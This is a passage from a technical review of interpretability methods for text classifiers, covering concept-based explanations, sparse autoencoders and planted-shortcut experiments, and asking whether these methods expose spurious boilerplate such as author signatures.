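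Their method divides a text into parts, such as runs of ten words, and calculates the dot product of each part's activations with each concept direction. It sets small values to zero. A small neural network, g, then tries to rebuild the original activations from these concept scores alone, and the rest of the classifier produces a label from the result. The completeness score is

η = (A_c − A_r)/(A − A_r),

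where A_c is the best accuracy achievable from the concept scores, A is the classifier's own accuracy and A_r is the accuracy of guessing. A score of 1 means that the concepts lose nothing.

ConceptSHAP divides this score among the concepts by their Shapley values, with η in place of the classifier's output.

Yeh and colleagues applied the method to a classifier of IMDB film reviews with 90% accuracy. Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of 88.8%. They describe the concepts by the words that occur most often in the 500 closest ten-word passages:

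| Frequent words | ConceptSHAP score | Average prediction after adding five passages |
|---|---|---|
| "worst", "awful", "waste" | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| "not", "too", "even", "2", "1" | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| "like", "character", "life" | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| "excellent", "perfectly", "wonderful" | 0.141 | 0.678 |

The last column comes from a separate check, in which the researchers added five of a concept's passages to the end of every test review and recorded the average prediction. The average was 0.516 before the additions, on a scale where 1 is fully positive, and all four concepts moved it in the expected direction. The four ConceptSHAP scores should add up to 0.97 but add up to 0.90, which suggests that the calculation includes an approximation.

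The digits in the second row are probably the reviewers' own scores, the spurious pattern that Ebert and colleagues found as a separate cluster in the same collection. One of the closest passages reads "normally it would earn at least 2 or 3". Yeh and colleagues noticed the ratings but took them as further evidence that the concept was negative. The ratings are easy to overlook because "not", "too" and "even" dominate the concept.

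High completeness doesn't rule out a missing pattern either. In this example, a score of 0.97 leaves 1.2 percentage points of accuracy unexplained. The "redirect talk" template made up about 1% of the Wikipedia comments discussed earlier, so a pattern that common could determine the label of every text containing it and still be missing from the concepts.

### Predicting a label without affecting it

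In the IMDB table, the concept with the largest share of completeness had a much weaker effect on the predictions than the concept ranked below it. Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, base their main objection to ConceptSHAP on this difference between completeness and effect. A direction in the activations can predict the classifier's label without causing it if both depend on something else in the text, just as ice cream sales predict sunburn because hot weather raises both.

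Their method, HI-Concept, measures a concept's impact by setting its score to zero and recording the change in the output:

I(c) = average over texts of |ψ(g(p)) − ψ(g(p without c))|.

Here p is the list of concept scores, g rebuilds the activations and ψ is the rest of the classifier. HI-Concept keeps ConceptSHAP's training objectives and adds two more, one for rebuilding the activations accurately and one that rewards high impact.

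Zhao and colleagues tested HI-Concept on two datasets, film reviews and AG News (news articles in four categories), using three classifiers with ten concepts each. For BERT on AG News, the average impact of a concept was 0.058, compared with 0.025 for ConceptSHAP. Removing a concept changed how accurately the concepts reproduced BERT's predictions by 10.5 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for ConceptSHAP. HI-Concept had the highest impact in five of the six combinations of classifier and dataset.

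These results are less decisive than they look, because the method trains g to change its output when a concept is removed. A large change could therefore come from g's sensitivity to missing scores rather than from the original classifier. A small change is also ambiguous, because if two concepts carry the same information, as "NNTP" and "Host" do in the newsgroup headers, removing either one may change nothing.

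One example, a ConceptSHAP concept for BERT on AG News, contains what look like traces of boilerplate. Its keywords include "gt", "lt" and "b" alongside "soccer" and "tuesday". The first two are probably remnants of the HTML codes for angle brackets, left over from extracting the articles from web pages. Zhao and colleagues present the concept as uninformative and give it a low impact. If that is right, the fragments were correlated with a category of news but BERT hardly used them, and someone who trusted ConceptSHAP would have tried to fix the wrong problem.

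The human study is poor evidence on this point. In each of 100 articles, four people each marked up to three words that they thought caused the predicted label. HI-Concept gave the marked words an average score of 0.83, and ConceptSHAP gave them 0.41. But the participants could only guess the causes from the article and the label. An explanation that correctly identified "lt" as the cause would have scored badly, because few people would have marked it.

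### Sparse autoencoders

ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept describe a classifier with a handful of concepts. A sparse autoencoder can have thousands, of which only a few are active at a time. It is a small network trained to copy the activations of another network through a wide middle layer:

z = σ(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂z + b₂.

Here x is the list of activations for one token (a word or part of a word), z is the list of feature values and x̂ is the copy. The function σ usually turns negative values into zeros. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

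‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|.

The first term penalises errors in the copy, and the second penalises the use of features. Activating a feature lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ times the feature's value. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest feature values for each token.

Afterwards, a person or a language model names each feature by reading the passages where it is most active. These names can be too broad. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined a feature described as "mentions of living rooms". In English, the feature had a 0.99 probability of ranking a sentence with the phrase above one without it. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, that probability fell to 0.64, and the feature was not active on the French phrase at all.

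The training loss does not use the classifier's labels, so the features can include any patterns in the texts, whether or not the classifier uses them. A signature that appears in twenty posts out of thousands adds very little to the total error, so it may not get its own feature.

Researchers usually train an autoencoder because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. They disagree about how common this problem is. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cite studies in which the activations of single neurons often matched concepts that people could name, but also work that found neurons no easier to interpret than random directions. How common the problem is may depend on the network's architecture. Where single neurons are interpretable, an analyst could skip the autoencoder and avoid the errors in its copy of the activations, but would still need to test whether the classifier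 uses what a neuron represents.

### Features tied to the label

Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, adapted the autoencoder to classification. Their method, ClassifSAE, works with one list of activations per text, taken from the token where the classifier gathers the information for its decision. It adds two terms to the loss:

L = λ₁L_SAE + λ₂L_class + λ₃L_sparse.

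L_class is the error of a small classifier that predicts the original labels from a subset of the features. Minimising it concentrates the features that matter for the label in that subset, and the method reports only that subset. L_sparse penalises any feature that is active in more than a chosen share of the texts (10% in the experiments).

The researchers compared ClassifSAE with four other methods on seven language models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to Llama with 8 billion. The models classified AG News articles and IMDB reviews, and labelled tweets for offensiveness and sentiment. Each method could use 20 concepts. To measure causal effect, they removed one concept at a time and counted how often the predicted label changed in texts where that concept was active.

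That restriction matters for memorised text. Suppose a feature is active in 1% of posts, and removing it changes the label in 80% of those posts. Averaged over all posts, the rate of label changes is only 0.8%, so the feature looks harmless.

The following figures are averages over the seven models, calculated from Le Bail and colleagues' results:

| Method | Labels changed | Texts where a concept is active | Original labels recovered |
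|---|---|---|---|
| Independent component analysis | 3.1% | 100% | 98.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.4% | 31.9% | 94.8% |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 6.9% | 30.1% | 94.9% |
| ClassifSAE | 13.4% | 9.3% | 96.9% |
| HI-Concept | 21.0% | 50.5% | 99.2% |

HI-Concept had the strongest effect on average, as expected from its training objective. With Llama, however, ClassifSAE had a stronger effect than HI-Concept (17.6% versus 7.3%). ClassifSAE was also faster on AG News, taking 14 minutes with Llama compared with 84 for HI-Concept.

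Le Bail and colleagues rate ClassifSAE's concepts as the most interpretable, using a measure that suits topics better than boilerplate. It uses a separate language model to calculate how similar in meaning all the texts that activate a concept are. A feature for sport scores well, but a feature for a signature might score badly because the same person could write about headaches in one post and politics in the next.

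The 10% limit could also cause problems, because "Posting" in the newsgroup data and "Reuters" in the ISOT articles are both well above it. The loss would penalise a single feature for either word, so the autoencoder might split it into several weaker features or push it out of the reported subset. A search for boilerplate therefore needs a higher limit. The published examples, which include clusters of articles about technology companies and cybersecurity, contain no obvious boilerplate.

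### Ranking thousands of features

An ordinary autoencoder produces too many features for an analyst to read. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that ranks these features by their link to the classifier's predictions and errors. The paper demonstrates the tool on a BERT classifier for AG News, using an autoencoder with 6,144 features, up to eight of which can be active on any token.

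For each feature, the tool collects the articles where the feature is active on at least one token and tabulates their predicted labels against their correct ones. The user can then rank features by the percentage of their articles with a particular combination of labels, such as "Business" as the prediction and "Sci/Tech" as the correct label. The user can also rank features by how often the classifier predicts a given label for their articles, or by its overall error rate on them.

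A memorised pattern is unlikely to rank high for errors on test texts from the same source, because it nearly always occurs with the correct label there. The analyst is more likely to find it in the ranking by predicted label, although that ranking will also include hundreds of legitimate features. To make the error ranking useful, the analyst would need texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label from the one the classifier associates with it.

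The rankings also treat weak and strong activations alike. One feature was most active on mentions of the Space Shuttle, but it also activated more weakly on "shuttled" and on an aircraft carrier called Enterprise. Kerrigan and colleagues state that the rankings show correlation, not a causal effect on the classifier.

In the pilot study, five PhD students who already knew about sparse autoencoders each explored the AG News classifier for half an hour. They found the rankings helpful, but several complained about unclear features. A common request was to see whole articles, since the tool displays only a few words around each activation. Seeing whole articles would help a great deal with boilerplate, because three words from a subscription notice look like ordinary text unless the reader can see that they always come at the end.

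### Punctuation, licences and stock refusals

Very few studies have used these methods to find boilerplate in a text classifier. The best examples come from classifiers that distinguish human-written from AI-generated text, and none of those examples is an author's signature.

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the single feature of Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, that best separated human text from ChatGPT's. The feature they found ranked an AI text above a human one 82% of the time, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. Their method used only the activations at the last token of each text. They found that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space, apparently because whoever compiled the collection had not trimmed the ends of the texts.

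The researchers found the same thing without an autoencoder by training an ordinary logistic regression on the same activations. When run over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it too responded most strongly to punctuation. Across 113 classification tasks, adding sparse autoencoder features to a set of standard methods slightly lowered average performance. The features can still be useful for inspection, because an autoencoder can separate several directions that a single regression would mix into one. But the regression takes less work, so it should come first.

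Typing quirks are common in such data. *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports how often three of them occur in texts from different language models: a comma with a space in front of it, a comma at the start of a new line, and an ellipsis of four or more dots.

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) came closest to finding boilerplate in the sense used here. They built AI-text detectors whose inputs are all named features. A language model describes each feature, a test measures how well the description predicts where the feature is active, and the detector keeps only the features that pass. A logistic regression then classifies the text using each feature's strongest activation.

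On COLING, a collection with texts from 41 language models, the most important feature of one detector was active on stock refusals such as "As an AI language model". Another detector's top features included ones for HTML attributes and software licence boilerplate. Both detectors use activations from Gemma-2-2b, which had not been trained to detect AI text. The findings therefore describe these detectors and the collection, and are not evidence that a neural detector trained on the same texts relies on lic

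ence boilerplate.

Dugan and colleagues suggest that detectors built on the untrained model may depend more on such clues to a text's source, but their results make this uncertain. On a separate part of COLING, whose texts differed from the training texts, the detector with the licence features had an F-score of 80.9%. Gemma-2-2b trained in the usual way scored 75.2% there, down from 98.0% on familiar texts.

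For peer reviews of scientific papers, the researchers did read the activations of a trained neural detector. All the trained detectors were nearly perfect on this collection, which made the researchers suspicious. The features bore them out:

| Feature | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Double colon after a bold heading | 11 | 54,293 |
| Opening square bracket in a list | 7 | 22,541 |
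| Closing bracket followed by a full stop | 45,779 | 30 |

Setting the double-colon feature to zero changed the detector's score by 0.67 on average, so the detector did use it. The score is the logarithm of the odds, and a change of 0.67 roughly halves the odds. A language model also rewrote reviews to remove one feature at a time, so that the features could be checked against real changes in the text. For peer reviews, the rank correlation between a feature's calculated importance and the effect of removing it from the text was between 0.69 and 0.81. For the detector with the licence features, the correlation was only about 0.4, so the importance of those features is less certain.

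Whether these patterns are spurious depends on the task. Dugan and colleagues argue that a formatting habit found in AI text in every setting may be legitimate evidence. A double colon after a heading seems more likely to reflect one model's response to one prompt. If so, a different prompt would remove it.

The feature names can be too broad, which matters especially for memorised passages. Suppose a feature is active on "Tom" only when "Hello" comes before it, and every "Tom" in the collection follows "Hello". A language model will probably describe the feature as "the word Tom", and the description will pass the test perfectly. Likewise, a feature that detects Banks's entire signature could be named "the word chastity". Dugan and colleagues wrote search patterns to match the descriptions of some of their features and found that about half were too broad to some degree.

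### Auditing the training texts with another model

Researchers can also use an autoencoder to search a collection for recurring phrases before training a classifier on it. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.3 only to read texts, and recorded which of roughly 65,000 autoencoder features were active in each. They then looked for pairs of features that often occurred together although their descriptions had little in common. In a large general collection, biographical features occurred with features for category lists because both came from Wikipedia pages.

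They also examined 10,000 of the examples used to train Tulu-3, a language model that answers questions. Features for mathematics in the questions correlated with a feature for "hope" in the answers, because an instruction had added the stock phrase "I hope it is correct" to the artificially generated answers. A language model asked to find correlations in the same texts did not find this one. Tulu-3 produced the phrase when answering new questions, sometimes even for programming problems, whereas a comparable Llama model never did.

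This is good evidence that the approach can find a memorised phrase that nobody suspected beforehand, but Tulu-3 generates text rather than classifying it. For a labelled collection, the equivalent search would pair each feature with each label. Like the word counts for "Posting", it would only produce a list of suspect pairs, and each pair would still need to be tested on the trained classifier.

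### Can a bottleneck keep the pattern out?

Dugan and colleagues' detectors are concept bottleneck classifiers. These score each concept and then choose the label from those scores alone, so the explanation is part of the classifier. Two designs from 2025 find their concepts without human annotation. CT-CBM uses a small language model to label concepts and adds important ones step by step until the set is complete enough. ECO-Concept extracts concepts automatically, has a large language model judge how understandable they are, and uses the judgements to train the classifier further.

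The classifier can still use the signature when it isn't on the list of concepts, because a neural network calculates the concept scores from the whole text. If Banks's signature always accompanies medical posts, the network could learn to give "recommends a drug" a score of 0.9 whenever the signature is present. The explanation would then attribute the label to a drug recommendation and hide the role of the signature. Adding concepts until the set is complete doesn't prevent this, and pressure to make concepts understandable might even encourage a plausible name for a concept that actually detects the signature.

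A strict bottleneck makes the problem easier to catch because the label depends only on the concept scores. If deleting the signature changes the label, at least one score must also have changed, and a developer can compare the scores before and after the deletion to see which concepts the signature affected. Some designs add a second route from the text to the label to improve accuracy. In those designs, the signature can change the label without changing any concept score.

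## Experiments with planted patterns

To check an explanation method, researchers need to know which features the classifier uses, and ordinary training doesn't reveal this. If LIME highlights "caltech" in a post and a gradient method highlights "keith", they have no independent record of which word the classifier used. Researchers can instead plant a pattern by inserting an artificial cue into some of the training texts, making the labels follow it, and confirming that the trained classifier follows it too. A faithful explanation should then rank the cue above everything else in the text.

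### How the test works

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, worked out a procedure for text classifiers. They used made-up words such as "#0" and "#1", which never occur in the original texts, to build three types of pattern:

- Single word. A text with "#0" has label 0, and a text with "#1" has label 1.
- Word in context. "#0" and "#1" decide the label only if another made-up word is also present.
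- Ordered pair. The text contains both "#0" and "#1", and whichever comes first gives the label.

To make a planted example, they picked a random real text, inserted the words at random positions and set the label by the rule, regardless of the text's content. These examples made each training set 20% larger, so about one training text in six contained the pattern. For the two-word patterns, they also put one of the words into some ordinary texts and kept those texts' labels, so that neither word alone was informative about the label.

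A classifier may fail to learn a planted pattern, so the procedure includes two tests on texts that all contain it. The classifier trained on the mixed data should label nearly all of them correctly, which would show that it has learned the rule. A classifier of the same design trained only on the original texts should do no better than guessing, which would show that nothing else in the texts reveals the label. The classifiers trained on mixed data all scored at least 99.7%, and those trained on the original texts all scored 50%, the same as guessing. On unmodified test texts, planting lowered accuracy by an average of at most 0.6 percentage points, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would have missed the fault.

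Two measures compare an explanation with the planted words. Precision at k is

p@k = (1/|D|) Σ |topₖ(x) ∩ planted(x)| / k,

where D is the set of test texts, k is the number of planted words in each text, and topₖ(x) is the set of the k highest-scoring words in text x. Mean rank is how far down the ranking a reader must go, on average, to find every planted word. Suppose two explanations both put one planted word first, but one ranks the other word third and the other ranks it fortieth. Both have a precision of 0.5. Their ranks are 3 and 40, and only a very patient reader would find both words in the second.

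### One word is easier than two

The experiments used BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. Both are far smaller than current language models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The texts were single sentences from film reviews, full IMDB reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The table gives each method's precision from Bastings and colleagues' results, averaged over the three collections. "Gradient length" is the length (L2 norm) of each word's gradient vector.

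| Classifier and method | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| LSTM, gradient length | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
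| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Gradient length scored at least 0.99 in seven of the nine BERT settings but only about 0.5 in six of the nine LSTM settings. Gradient times input scored perfectly for single words on the LSTM but poorly in every BERT setting. Bastings and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that BERT's residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, make the gradients less noisy. Each result comes from a single trained classifier and a single run.

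Small choices within a method mattered almost as much as the choice of method. Averaging the entries of the gradient vector instead of taking its length lowered the precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46, presumably because positive and negative entries cancel out. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had used the averaged version, which Bastings and colleagues blame for their very poor results on a planted single word. The 64% that Pezeshkpour and colleagues reported for gradients on IMDB scores may therefore understate how well gradients can perform. For integrated gradients on BERT, the choice of reference text made a large difference, but raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made very little.

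LIME was nearly perfect on single words and clearly weaker on pairs. On full IMDB reviews with the word-in-context pattern, its precision for BERT was 0.77 and its mean rank was 97. Assuming its top two words always included at least one planted word, they included both in 54% of reviews, and in the rest the missing word ranked about 210th on average. The reviews average about 240 tokens. In those cases, a reader of the highlights would see half of the pattern and have no reason to look for the rest.

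### From two words to a signature

Bastings and colleagues did not test patterns as long as a ten-word signature. LIME did worse with two words than with one, which suggests it would do worse still with ten, but two results are too few to extrapolate that far reliably. Gradient length on BERT looks more promising because it kept its precision with two words, although its scores would not show which label the signature favoured.

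A longer pattern may have more than one right explanation, because a classifier can learn to recognise only part of it. Suppose researchers plant a complete signature and the classifier learns only the word "chastity". It would still pass both verification tests, since it would label every text with the signature correctly. A perfect explanation would highlight only "chastity", but its precision at ten could be as low as 0.1. To force a classifier to use all ten words, researchers would have to scatter incomplete signatures among texts with the other label, much as Bastings and colleagues scattered single words. Scoring the signature as one unit avoids the problem.

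Real signatures differ from the planted words in other ways too. They are unbroken passages, usually at the end of a text, made up of ordinary words that also occur elsewhere. They appear in far fewer than one in six texts.

### Actors' names in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a rarer and more natural cue, actors' names. They shortened IMDB reviews to two sentences, used software to find the names, and replaced some of them so that one actor appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones. They repeated the experiment with four arbitrarily chosen pairs of actors, such as Morgan Freeman (positive) and Adam Sandler (negative). For the classifier, they trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on 24,862 reviews.

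With a planted name in just 0.3% of the training reviews, the average accuracy over the four pairs was as follows:

| Test reviews | Name planted in positive reviews | Original name | Name planted in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

The wrong name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. At a frequency of 1%, the model correctly classified only 1% to 7% of the negative reviews that contained the "positive" actor. At 0.1%, or 24 reviews, accuracy on negative reviews fell by about 15 points with Morgan Freeman or Cate Blanchett, but by less than one point with Meryl Streep or Tom Hanks. This difference may be due to chance variation between training runs. Planting a pattern does not prove that a classifier uses it, so the verification tests are important.

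At the same 0.1% frequency, accuracy fell by about 4 points even when a fifth of the reviews containing each name had the opposite label from the rest.

Eshuijs and colleagues then traced how the name affected the predicted label inside GPT-2. They ran the model on a positive review containing the "negative" actor's name, and on the same review with a neutral name of the same length. They copied the activations of one component at a time from the neutral run into the original run. If this changed the model's preference between the two labels, the component carried part of the pattern.

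The largest effects came from a few attention heads in the last two layers. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and these heads copied evidence for a label from the name to the final token, where GPT-2 gives its answer. The heads depended mainly on a part of the first layer that processes each token separately. To check this, the researchers ran the model with a neutral name and replaced only the activations along this route with those from the run with the "negative" actor. This reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% of its effect on negative ones, so much of the effect must come through other routes.

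### Scoring words by what the heads copy

This finding led Eshuijs and colleagues to a word-level method called Head-based Token Attribution, or HTA. The score for token i is

HTA(i) = Σ Aₕ(i) · LD(xᵢWₕ),

summed over the heads whose output clearly favours one label. Aₕ(i) is the attention that head h gives to token i from the end of the text, xᵢ is the list of activations for that token, and Wₕ is the matrix that the head applies to whatever it copies. LD measures how much the result favours one label over the other. A token therefore scores highly if it carries evidence for a label and a head actually copies that evidence.

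The researchers tested HTA on 1,000 positive reviews, giving each one the planted "negative" name and then a random name. They compared the scores of the planted and random names using two statistics. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a planted name scores higher than a random one. Cohen's d is the difference between the average scores divided by their pooled standard deviation. HTA and LIME did about equally well on AUROC, and both beat integrated gradients. HTA did better on Cohen's d, which makes it easier to choose a cutoff from a few examples. It also needs much less compute than LIME, because it runs the model once per text while LIME needs up to thousands of runs.

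However, the test only measured whether HTA can tell a planted name from other names, at positions the researchers already knew. A developer with no prior suspicion would first have to notice the name among all the other words. In the same experiments, the most important head did not distinguish planted names from random ones when the planted name was very rare.

HTA might also give its highest score to the last word of a signature or even to a full stop, and Eshuijs and colleagues themselves warn about the full stop. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so a later token can hold information about everything before it. In a review that ended with "4/10", HTA gave its highest score to "10", because the rating is only clear once both numbers have appeared.

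Switching off the heads that HTA identified reduced the average drop in accuracy caused by a wrong name from 30 points to 6. Accuracy on reviews with the original names changed by less than one point. In negative reviews, the "positive" actor's name still lowered accuracy by 11 points.

### A planted "Site:" line

Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, planted a pattern closer to real boilerplate. Their classifier, built on Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, assigned one of ten digit labels to a picture of a digit paired with a short text record. In 2% of the inputs, the record contained a line beginning "Site:" that revealed the label, while the other evidence was random. When the line contradicted the rest of the input, the classifier chose the label indicated by the line 77% of the time.

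The Counterfactual Modality Attribution method searches for small changes to the picture and the text that together change the label. It then restores the original picture and text one at a time to measure how much each contributes. The text accounted for 41.2% of the total contribution on average without a planted cue, and 72.9% among predictions that followed the planted "Site:" line. The method flags a prediction for review if its balance of picture and text is unusual compared with a sample of 200 training inputs.

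| Review threshold | Predictions flagged with the "Site:" line | False alarms without a planted cue |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61.9% | 0% |
| 10% | 73.8% | 0% |
| 20% | 81.0% | 4.4% |

The figures are consistent with samples of only 14 inputs in the middle column and 15 in the last, each explained three times, so they are rough. Counterfactual Modality Attribution also located the planted line, with an overlap of 1.00 between the text it changed and the planted text, compared with 0.62 for KernelSHAP and 0.24 for gradient times input. Part of that advantage comes from replacing whole lines of the record, which means the method only has to pick the right one. Whole lines are a sensible unit for headers and signatures.

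The flagging step compares the text with the picture, so it has no equivalent for a classifier that reads only text. It also looks for unusual predictions, so a pattern such as the Reuters dateline, which appears in nearly every real article in ISOT, would not stand out. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that common shortcuts may go undetected.

### When the user does not know the pattern

In all these tests, the researchers knew what to look for and applied the explanations to texts that contained it. A developer with an unfamiliar classifier may not know what to look for or have texts that contain it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied that situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, but only with images. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred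 background in one class. They counted a classifier as faulty if adding the planted signal moved more than 85% of other images into that class, and as normal if none of the signals moved more than 10%.

For feature attribution, the image counterpart of word scores, the experiments measured the similarity between heat maps on a scale where 1 means identical. On hand X-rays with the tag, the faulty classifier's maps had similarities of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that marked only the tag. The methods could therefore confirm a suspicion about a visible signal, but they were much less reliable for the blur, which covers no distinct object.

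The harder case used images without the tag, since a developer who doesn't know about a tag may never examine an image that has one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the faulty classifier's maps with a normal classifier's and concluded that the maps would not reveal the fault. Their similarity scores are hard to interpret. Three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the paper's own scale, so the maps did differ. But a developer usually has only one classifier, with no normal one to compare it with.

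TCAV, a concept activation method, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers included them as concepts. When they tested only medical concepts, they found no statistically significant difference between the results for the faulty and normal classifiers. Training-point ranking, which lists the training images that most influenced a prediction, returned more images with the planted signal if the test image also had it, so this method also depends on someone choosing a test image that contains the signal.

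The researchers also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Without an explanation, participants gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 4. Those who saw an explanation but did not know about possible spurious signals gave it a median of 3, whichever explanation method they saw, so they did not reject it. Among those who did know about possible spurious signals, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median of 2.

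### A reply, and a detector trained in advance

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected to these measures in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They built an "explanation method" that produced only noise, and its heat maps still scored 0.965 for similarity to the correct ones when the signal was known. Scores for different kinds of explanation also have different units, so they cannot be used to compare a heat map with a list of concepts.

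Their alternative replaces the human user with a second classifier, called a detector. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal image classifiers. They trained the detector on explanations from 70 of each, then measured how often it correctly identified the other 60 as faulty or normal. An accuracy of 0.5 means the detector learned nothing useful from the explanations.

Some images had no planted signal and came from classes unconnected to it. On such images of coloured 3D shapes, the detector was right at least 98% of the time using integrated gradients, although the heat maps showed no visible sign of a fault. On simpler 2D shapes, it was right only 59% to 69% of the time. Concept extraction, which reads named concepts from a network's activations, did worst overall, with accuracies between 57% and 74% across all images.

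So explanations can contain traces of an unknown pattern that people cannot see. This only partly answers Adebayo and colleagues, because the detector had already learned from 70 classifiers with exactly the same planted signal. To use this method, someone auditing a medical text classifier would need dozens of classifiers with Banks's signature planted in them, and anyone who could build those would already suspect the signature. The experiments did not test whether a detector trained on one planted pattern can recognise another, which would be more useful to know. Like Adebayo and colleagues, Cardozo and colleagues worked only with images.

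### False alarms

Explanations can also flag a pattern that the classifier does not use. Adebayo and colleagues showed tagged X-rays of hands to a normal classifier, which ignored the tag. The heat maps still had similarities of 0.46 to 0.61 to a map that marked only the tag, and the similarities for dogs were 0.73 to 0.81. TCAV was less prone to this error. Other concept vectors can mislead in a different way, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed with vectors that detected an object's usual surroundings.

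Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, found a similar problem in text. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 successor, on sequences of 20 random tokens, such as commas and full stops. The labels were also random, so there was nothing to learn, and the classifiers performed at chance. If an explanation method had no bias, its highest-scoring token would fall equally often at each of the 20 positions. They measured how far each method departed from this even spread on a scale from 0 to 1, averaging over ten training runs.

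For BERT, the departure was 0.39 to 0.53 with plain gradients and 0.15 to 0.24 with LIME, and the bias mostly favoured the end of the sequence. ModernBERT was less biased towards particular positions overall, but the departure reached 0.66 with plain gradients on one type of sequence, with a strong preference for the start. These biases matter because headers appear at the start of a document and signatures at the end. A BERT explanation may highlight a signature partly because of its position.

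Gradients also did best on BERT in the planted tests. The two results are compatible because a method can identify a strong pattern when there is one and still highlight an arbitrary position when there isn't. Some of the highlights may even be accurate, because a classifier trained on random labels may still respond more to certain positions. Kamp and colleagues note that their main measure mixes the classifier's bias with the method's. The method that disagreed most with the others was usually also the most biased, so a highlight that only one method produces is more suspect.

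Deleting the highlighted token is a good safeguard against misleading explanations. When Kamp and colleagues did this, the classifier's output barely changed, whichever explanation method had highlighted the token. They present this as a weakness of deletion tests, which did not reveal that plain gradients were the most biased method. But a developer could correctly conclude from the result that no single token mattered to the classifier.

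A 2024 proof cited in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It shows that methods whose scores add up to the change in output and combine linearly across models, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, can sometimes do no better than random guessing at identifying spurious features. The proof does not show that this is usual, and in Bastings and colleagues' experiments, integrated gradients usually did far better than a random ranking, which had a precision of at most 0.10.

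### Planted tests of concepts

Many recent planted-pattern tests of concept-level methods use images or sound. For text, Jiang and colleagues provide a close equivalent, although they audited a collection rather than a classifier. They added ten artificial texts to 990 ordinary ones, so that unusual combinations appeared in about 1% of the collection. Examples were Croatian text full of emojis and baseball rules explained in slang. They then ran the search described earlier, which scores each pair of sparse autoencoder features by its normalised pointwise mutual information,

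ln[p(i, j) / (p(i)p(j))] / −ln p(i, j),

where p(i, j) is the share of texts in which both features are active. The score is 1 for two features that always appear together, however rare they are, which suits signatures better than a measure that rewards frequency.

The search recovered the planted combinations of language, topic and tone. A language model that read the same texts found them only some of the time, and its results changed when the researchers shuffled the texts. This is encouraging for detecting rare boilerplate, but the researchers did not plant fixed passages.

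Two other text benchmarks start from a concept that is already named. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains a classifier on biased data about people's professions, identifies the autoencoder features linked to a known spurious signal, and removes them. It measures success by accuracy on balanced data, so it tests removing a spurious signal more than finding one. *LIBERTy* (2026) uses an explicit causal model to generate pairs of texts that differ in one concept and whatever depends on it. It then compares each explanation with the actual change in a language model's prediction. This provides a correct answer to check explanations against without planting anything in the training data, but only for the concepts in the causal model.

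Some designs from the image and audio studies would transfer well to text. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a coloured block in 0% to 100% of the training images, in steps of ten points, and trained a classifier at each level. The average strength of the method's scores for a fixed list of real concepts correlated with the classifiers' reliance on the block, at 0.85 on one collection and 0.82 on another. A text version could vary the share of posts with a signature and check whether the scores for symptoms and treatments change.

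A classifier may not have learned the planted sound, so *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tests whether it does significantly better on recordings that contain the sound. If it does, the researchers expect their method to name the sound. If not, they judge the method as they would for a classifier trained on clean recordings.

*ICON decomposition* (2026) adds a decoy to the audit data. The paper trains a classifier to rely on a microscope lens planted in images of melanoma, then audits it with images in which a timestamp accompanies the lens increasingly often, up to a correlation of 0.95. Because the classifier learned to use the lens, a method that flags the timestamp raises a false alarm. The equivalent for text would be to train a classifier on posts signed with a name alone, then audit it with posts in which an e-mail address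 nearly always follows the name.

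## Do explanations help people find the fault?

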